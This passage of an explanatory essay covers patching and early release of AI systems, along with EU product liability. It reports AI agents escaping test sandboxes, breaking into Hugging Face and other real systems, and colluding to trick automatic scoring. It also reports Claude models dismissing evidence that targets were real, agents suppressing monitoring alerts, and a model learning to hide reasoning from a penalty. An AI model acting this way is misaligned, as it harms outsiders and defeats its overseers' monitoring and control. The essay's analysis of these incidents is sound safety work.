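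Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring process could not see the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty had taught the model to leave them out. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains this policy.

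An ordinary patch can also fail. When Boeing updated its flight computers, they would not start, so the failure was obvious. A failure in a retrained model may be hidden, so the developer needs a test that was not part of the training. Even a good result on that test leaves some doubt.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI defends early release as a way of making AI safer. It calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting problems that appear in use. In a 2023 statement on safety, it argued that laboratory work can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system, and so "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of making safer ones. It repeated the argument in its account of the flattering update, writing that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users".

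This argument has some merit. One of the biggest lessons OpenAI took from the episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. No test designed in 2024 would have given this use enough weight. Within three days, millions of users exposed what the company's own checks had missed. The argument resembles August and Niculescu's model of users as testers.

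The case for learning from use, however, applies best to faults that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had told its models to avoid it, so it had reason to test for it before launch, but it did not. It could have run such a test without exposing 500 million people to a sycophantic model, and it added one afterwards.

Users are also unreliable testers of this kind of fault. In August and Niculescu's model, people report bugs because bugs annoy them. But flattery pleases many of the people it misleads, so they gave positive feedback instead of reporting a problem. The same ratings that helped cause the fault also helped the update pass its trial. The correction depended on users who disliked the praise and complained. If the update had been slightly subtler, or if fewer people had found it embarrassing, OpenAI might have kept it for months.

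The people who bear the risk haven't agreed to it. OpenAI didn't announce the April update beforehand, so users couldn't choose to wait. The volunteer trial it later planned would keep most of the benefits of iterative deployment and expose far fewer people. But it would take longer, which could let competitors get ahead.

### Whether rivals shortened the testing

OpenAI doesn't mention competition in either of its accounts, and there is no public evidence that it rushed the tests of the April update. According to OpenAI, those tests measured the wrong things, and another month of them might have produced the same result. There is better evidence of rushed testing for other models.

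*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Raine family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI chose the date to beat Google. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. The catastrophic-risk tests covered dangers such as help with weapons, so more time for them would probably not have revealed much about how the model treats a lonely teenager.

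In April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models, when they had previously had months. Its sources, eight people familiar with the testing, attributed the change to pressure to keep up with rivals. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, which may well account for some of the reduction. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

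Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google released the model in March 2025 and published the main document on its risks only weeks later. An expert on AI governance told them that the document was "meager" and "worrisome". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues that the release broke promises Google had made to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The delay does not prove that Google tested the model late, but it meant that outsiders could not check the tests while the first users were trying the model.

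Some AI companies' safety policies say that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for preventing severe harm, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer, stating that the company's adoption of the measures it described might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

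There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already on sale elsewhere, a company that holds back may protect hardly anyone and will lose its customers. But if every developer has a similar clause, the least careful of them can lower the standard for all. This resembles the race to the bottom that Choi and colleagues describe. OpenAI's promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders see this happening.

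Anthropic has gone further in the same direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, although a 2024 version allowed it to lower the safeguards if a rival had already created the danger. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the firm commitment to pause and separated the steps Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now comes with a public roadmap of safety goals. In November 2026, Cheng pointed out that the roadmap had no goal for alignment, the work of making a model's aims match those of its developers.

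After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a wide release. It also asked for regulation that would apply such rules equally to every leading developer. A company that loses customers when it tests longer than its rivals has an obvious interest in that request, because a delay harms each company much less when all of them must accept it.

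## AI releases and actions that no update can call back

OpenAI could roll ChatGPT back in about a day because it ran the model on its own computers. A company has no such control over a picture its model has already produced, a copy of the model on someone else's disk, or data the model has taken from another organisation's server, and correcting the model changes none of them.

### Grok's altered photographs

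On 29 December 2025 the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users sent it large numbers of requests to undress women and children in real photographs or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. The feature did not require consent from the people in the photographs, many of whom had probably never used Grok. One person pictured was a girl who had posted a selfie before school, according to *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

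| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X introduces the feature |
| 9 January 2026 | X limits it to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia announce blocks on Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing real people in pictures, and California opens an investigation |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

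Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This total is higher partly because it includes images of men and children.

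CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. That figure is less certain because it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The analysis did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, so it doesn't show how many people Grok's users harmed.

X and xAI controlled both the tool and the site, and could have switched the feature off as soon as the first complaints arrived. They left it open to everyone for 11 days, during which Grok made an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day. The first restriction exempted paying users, and people without a subscription could still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

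The limits of 14 January also failed. Reuters reported in February that its journalists had sent Grok photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and for 29 of 43 (67 per cent) at the end of the month, a fall that could be due to chance. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests from Reuters.

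So xAI was not under pressure to match its rivals' low standard. It may have wanted to attract users by being more permissive. That February, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had loosened its limits on sexual material to make Grok more popular. There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI counted on a later fix, but this use of the feature was easy to foresee because it could alter any photograph on the site.

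Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about a month, after X promised stronger safeguards. The British government had meanwhile pressed X to "ensure full compliance with UK law", as Gilmour (2026) reported in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. These measures were aimed at Grok's future behavior.

X could also delete the images it hosted, but CCDH found that 29 per cent of the sexualised pictures of children in its sample were still publicly available there on 15 January. Neither company could delete copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere. Since May 2026, an American law, the Take It Down Act, has required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but the victim has to find a copy first. Other services give a picture a digital fingerprint so that participating sites can block it. Both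 measures slow the spread, but neither removes files from private phones.

### Weights on other people's computers

Developers sometimes give away the model itself. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The French company Mistral had done the same in late October with Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights.

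Amazon can correct any copy of Ergo that it runs itself, publish a better version, change the licence for later versions or take the file off its download page, but none of this changes the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies run without contacting Amazon, so it can't force an update or see what people do with them. Amazon also can't be sure how many copies exist, because anyone who has one can make another. People can also remove the safeguards built into a downloaded model.

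Owners of websites that run on PHP also have to install patches themselves, but nearly all of them want the protection. Someone who downloaded a model for its dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old version. Suppose that 100,000 people have a copy, 20 of them want to misuse it, and 99.9 per cent of all owners switch to a safer version. That is a higher completion rate than the 98.8 per cent in Tesla's Autopilot recall, but the 100 people who don't switch probably include all 20 who want to misuse the model.

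The image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how little withdrawing a model achieves. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found child abuse images in a public dataset that supplied its training data, and advised websites to stop distributing versions of the model without safety measures. Runway, which had published the model, took it down in August 2024, apparently without explaining why, but other people put the same file back online.

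The maker of a very large model may keep some influence after release. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap disk, but running the model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Many users therefore rent computers from cloud companies, which could agree to stop offering a faulty version.

There is still a serious case for publishing weights. Outside researchers can examine the model directly instead of relying on its maker's account, and they can fix faults without waiting for the maker. Open release also leaves less power with the few companies that can afford to train leading models, and with the governments that regulate them. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers everywhere lost access for 19 days, whereas nobody can switch off a model that users have downloaded.

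Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, had a more urgent need for one in July. After a break-in, its staff tried to analyse the attacker's records with leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the work because they couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. They also kept the stolen passwords in those records on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. (Its business depends on open models, so it has an interest in showing their value.)

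How much risk an open release adds depends on what people could already get. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the copy did worse than o3, a hosted model OpenAI was already selling, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. This supports the view that one more release adds little risk, but each release also raises the baseline for judging the next, so small increases can add up. If every release were 5 per cent more capable than the last, ten releases would produce a gain of 63 per cent.

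Developers also differ in how well they protect the models they release against misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre has an interest in promoting American AI. The American models tested included gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so open weights alone probably don't explain the gap.

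Criminals and spies also misuse hosted models, but the provider can step in. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers, who it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude against about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days it banned their accounts and warned the targets. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, no provider would have seen them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, likewise says that misuse of open models is harder to prevent and trace because people can run them without anyone monitoring them.

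### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attackers at Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
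|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI starts a security response after a service inside its research system fails |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown AI system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
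| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The agents had messaged one another through the service that failed in early July, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI let two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. By then the agents could already produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly. Most of the 700 joined to learn how the automatic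 scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several of its passwords and access keys, but had not tampered with the public models it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the keys, hired outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and advised its users to replace their own keys. The agents also broke into four accounts on other companies' services, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

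Some of this damage was reversible. Once Hugging Face cancelled a stolen key, any copy of it became useless. It could not disable copies of a dataset this way, and its staff could not recover the days they spent on the response.

Hugging Face has not published what the attack cost it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

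No patch after release could have prevented any of this. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale that month, but the copies involved were running in a test without the safeguards in customers' versions.

The break-in also complicates the argument for testing longer before launch. In the economic models of early release, testing takes a firm's time and money but harms nobody, which is true of testing a word processor. But a test of hacking ability can harm outsiders if the model gets out, so more testing makes people safer only if the company contains and watches the tests.

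### The incidents that Anthropic found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and within another day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August, a search for further records turned up a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in setting up the tests had left the connection open.

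| Model | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and several hundred rows of data from a real company, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, then stopped on concluding that it was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to end its task |

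The fourth incident dated from January 2026, so Anthropic took about seven months to find it. The earliest of the others dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. The harmful software was online for about an hour before the public library that hosted it removed it automatically, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

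Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude had reasoned in writing that the real systems were part of a simulation. It changed its view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Claude was more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned, because the models dismissed inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed.

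Closing the internet connection was simple, but correcting the model is much harder. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. This is an improvement, but the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and did not find a single one.

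The incidents also exposed a weakness in one of its new safeguards, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model reasoned that nothing was real and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Other new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

Anthropic later searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. METR is investigating independently. The search does not cover a separate case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

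### OpenAI's pauses and new procedures

OpenAI could not undo the break-in, but it could correct the procedures that had let agents escape and go unnoticed. It immediately stopped using its leading models for research involving code execution or internet access, then let projects resume as it secured them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that it had paused one kind of training on its next planned models for two weeks.

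OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July it had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and left some tests unmonitored. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff are expected to stop the work if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company racing its rivals has an obvious temptation to save money on monitoring, although nothing published shows that this is why OpenAI's earlier monitoring had gaps.

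The new arrangements failed in part on 20 September. An agent in training, which was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown also failed, so someone had to stop the run by hand.

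| | July break-in | September escape |
|---|---|---|
| Time until OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert | 10 days after the attack on Hugging Face began | 15 minutes |
| Time until the activity stopped | The attack was over before OpenAI knew of it | Nearly three hours |
| Known effect on outsiders | Stolen data and keys, four accounts broken into | Questions sent to a chatbot |

The September agent was attempting something much less harmful, so much of the result in the last row was due to luck. The improvement in the first row probably came from the new monitoring.

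OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers to internet access. It abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product that had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

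OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the procedures that followed. OpenAI now trains its leading models without an internet connection and has its strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it can stop a model even if a researcher hasn't written a stop command into a program. If the control system breaks down, the models' output also stops.

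The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor orders a halt. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over roughly five days, most of which failed. At that average pace, the agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds, about 45 in the 18 minutes before a person acknowledged September's alert, and about 400 in the time it took to stop that run. In July the halt system would have made no difference, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was a run to halt. Most of the exposure time here passes before anyone notices the fault, as it did with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

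OpenAI has divided a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. Internal use carries its own risks, because staff use the model outside its sealed environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to present structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier training run. It calls a full safety case, like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star", so the reviews don't yet meet that standard.

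Outsiders have little way to check how well all this works, and they still depend on the company to tell them when it fails. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards made such a step unnecessary, and neither company stopped development altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged that pausing hurt it competitively. It now proposes that all leading developers accept the same checks before building more capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not yet specified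 what a developer would have to do to pass the first check.

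## European product liability law and who pays for harm before the fix

A firm that can patch its product has more reason to ship early if other people bear the harm it does before the patch. Product liability law determines how much of that harm the firm has to pay for. The European Parliament and Council's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

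### Who can claim, and for what

Any injured person can claim, including a pedestrian who never bought the product, but a company can't. Software counts as a product whether it runs in a car, on a phone or on the provider's own computers, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Three kinds of damage qualify: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for work.

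The table applies these rules to some invented cases in Europe.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes a car hit and kill a pedestrian | Yes | It doesn't matter who bought the car |
| A faulty update deletes family photographs | Usually | The maker pays to recover them, unless the owner has a backup |
| A faulty security update grounds an airline | No | The airline is a company |
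| An app leaks personal data | No | Privacy law deals with leaks separately |
| An AI agent loses its user's savings | No | Purely financial losses don't count |
| A chatbot's advice worsens a mental illness | Perhaps | The provider may argue that advice is information, not a product |

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures someone, but not for the money it loses. It is less clear whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers, because it excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, but the chatbot's software generates its answers. The European Parliament and Council write in the preamble that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. That probably helps the victim, but no court has ruled on it yet.

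Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, even when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The directive's preamble gives the example of a machine operator who stops concentrating, so a European carmaker would find it hard to defend a system like Autopilot by blaming inattentive drivers. A court could reduce a driver's compensation if he was partly at fault, but the driver's fault wouldn't reduce what the maker owed an injured pedestrian.

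### Defects that arise after sale

Under the 1985 law, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That was reasonable for a kettle that someone else had damaged. But Tesla's October 2021 update caused false braking in cars that did not have the fault when they were sold. If a similar update had injured someone in Europe, the old rule might have protected the maker.

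The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service or a missing safety update, provided the cause is within the maker's control. The maker has control for as long as it can supply updates. The ability to patch therefore makes early release cheaper but also extends the maker's liability.

The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a maker that could have supplied a necessary safety update and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm. Announcing the end of support therefore doesn't seem to end liability. If the maker supplies the update and the owner doesn't install it, the maker is not liable for harm that results from not installing it. The maker owes the same amount if a hacker exploited a defect in the product to cause the harm.

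Makers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available. For a product they can still update, they must show that this was true from launch until the product left their control. This gives them a reason to keep looking for defects, because one that nobody could have found at launch may be discoverable two years later. Countries can restrict this defence, and Finland plans to exclude it altogether.

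A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period because the law treats the result as a new product, but ordinary patches don't.

### Open-source software

The exemption for free and open-source software applies only when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The PHP language is probably exempt when volunteers and a nonprofit give it away. A company that builds PHP into a product it sells is liable for flaws in PHP too.

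The directive covers free products that a business supplies commercially, including those supplied in exchange for personal data, so being free of charge isn't enough to qualify for the open-source exemption. Amazon might therefore struggle to claim the exemption for Ergo, its open-weight model, if a court decided that it had published the model to attract customers. It is also unclear whether weights alone count as open-source software. Someone who substantially modifies a downloaded model, for example by removing its safeguards, and then offers it commercially can become liable as its manufacturer.

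### Evidence and presumptions

A defect is hard to prove when the maker holds the test results and the records of what the software did. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

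The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. When a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove a defect or a causal link fully, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The maker can rebut all these presumptions.

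The rule on complex cases could decide many claims about AI. National courts often require a high degree of probability, so a family who showed a 60 per cent likelihood that a chatbot had caused an injury might have lost before and could win now. But the rule doesn't help when a product slightly raises a risk that is already common. Suppose a chatbot increased the risk of suicide among its users by 20 per cent. It would have caused one in six of their suicides, but without further evidence no single family could show that it was the likely cause, so the provider could owe nothing to any of them.

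### Where the law applies

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules. But a car sold in 2024 would probably come under the new law if a later update let it drive without supervision, provided that this changed the car's risks and the maker hadn't foreseen the change in its original risk assessment.

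The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many look likely to be late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia that July, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith. Germany's parliament followed on 8 October. Other countries may have adopted theirs since Reed Smith published the overview in August, when Slovakia and the Netherlands already had bills in parliament.

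*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had published a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, thinks the product liability directive matters more than the EU's AI Act for small firms that build software. In countries that miss the deadline, people injured by a private company's product will probably have to rely on the old national law until the new one passes.

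### What the maker pays for 90 injuries

The hypothetical defect in the first section harmed two people a day for 45 days, or 90 people. Suppose each injury costs the victim €20,000, for a total of €1.8 million, and an earlier launch earns the maker an extra €1 million. The table leaves out the cost of writing the patch.

| Share of the harm the maker pays | Payments to victims | Maker's result from launching early | What the maker saves by noticing the fault 25 days sooner |
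|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €1 million gain | €0 |
| A third | €0.6 million | €0.4 million gain | €0.33 million |
| All | €1.8 million | €0.8 million loss | €1 million |

Launching early is profitable as long as the maker pays for less than about 56 per cent of the harm. Even under a strict law, the maker could easily pay for only a third, because some victims never learn that software was to blame and others can't afford to sue.

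Liability also affects how hard the maker looks for faults after launch. If it finds this fault in 5 days instead of 30, the fault harms 40 people. A maker that pays for all the harm then owes €800,000 and still gains €200,000 from launching early, less the cost of the extra monitoring. A maker that pays nothing has no such reason to find the fault sooner.

Full liability can also delay a product that people would be better off having. Suppose customers gain €1.5 million from getting this one early, beyond what they pay. With the original exposure time, early launch is worth €0.7 million to society (the maker's €1 million plus the customers' €1.5 million, minus the €1.8 million of harm). But a maker that pays for all the harm and can't collect the customers' gain would lose €0.8 million, so it waits. This is the excessive caution in the model of Choi and colleagues.

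If a product kills people, no payment can cover all the harm. The directive leaves the calculation of compensation to national law. German courts use about €10,000 as a guide for a bereaved relative's grief, plus funeral costs and lost financial support. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. These figures measure different things, but they suggest a maker can pay everything a court orders and still bear only a small part of the harm.

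### Repairs and reporting under American law

A maker may hesitate to patch a dangerous fault if victims can use the patch as evidence that the old version was defective. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the rules of evidence bars claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. They can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the maker denies it.

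In 1974 California's Supreme Court declined to apply the state's rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault to strict product liability claims. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep a jury from hearing about the repair. This reasoning seems even stronger for software, because one patch can protect a million users. Under the European directive, a court can consider an update along with other evidence, but can't find the earlier version defective solely because a better one followed.

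American makers may also have to report a defect they have already repaired, as NHTSA made clear for carmakers in a 2021 letter to Tesla. Makers of many other consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Without such reports, people injured before a quick patch might never learn that a defect caused their injuries.

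### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He calls this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community and that a state can sue over. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices.

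California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents".

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said it would keep working with the attorney general. The incidents at Anthropic support the claim that the problem is common. But several companies taking the same risk is also a reason to hold all of them liable, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

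The European directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and OpenAI had never put the prototype that led the attack on the market. Jahangir (2026) discusses this gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless conduct involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. European lawmakers now disagree about reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

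Hugging Face chose not to sue, so a lawsuit by the state is one of the few things that might make OpenAI pay for the attack. Taking away a company's profits could also deter it when nobody can quantify the harm. In the invented example, a maker that pays its victims nothing gains €1 million by launching early, and losing that profit would remove the incentive to do so. Calculating what OpenAI earned by testing an unreleased model with weak safeguards would be harder.

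Public nuisance claims against manufacturers have had mixed results. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million in a long-running California case over lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California's case against OpenAI is at an early stage.

### Whether liability makes products safer

The law firm Covington (2025) expects the European directive to lead to more claims. Whether more claims will make software safer is uncertain, because most of the evidence on liability concerns physical goods. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers facing moderate liability costs spent more on research and development, while those facing very high costs spent less. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after American suppliers of implant materials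 faced a surge in liability risk in the 1990s. This suggests that lawsuits can hold back useful products even when they target a supplier.

Two studies found fewer accidents where liability was weaker. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) linked about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000 to American laws that limited injury lawsuits, perhaps because the laws made medical care and safety products more affordable. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) examined a 1994 law that protected makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits once a plane was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely when planes passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

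Owners of web servers can likewise protect themselves by installing patches, and the directive still gives them some reason to, because courts can reduce compensation for people who carelessly don't. But a pedestrian can't install a car's update, and an airline passenger couldn't have corrected MCAS, so the aircraft study is a weak argument against making manufacturers pay for harm to people like them.

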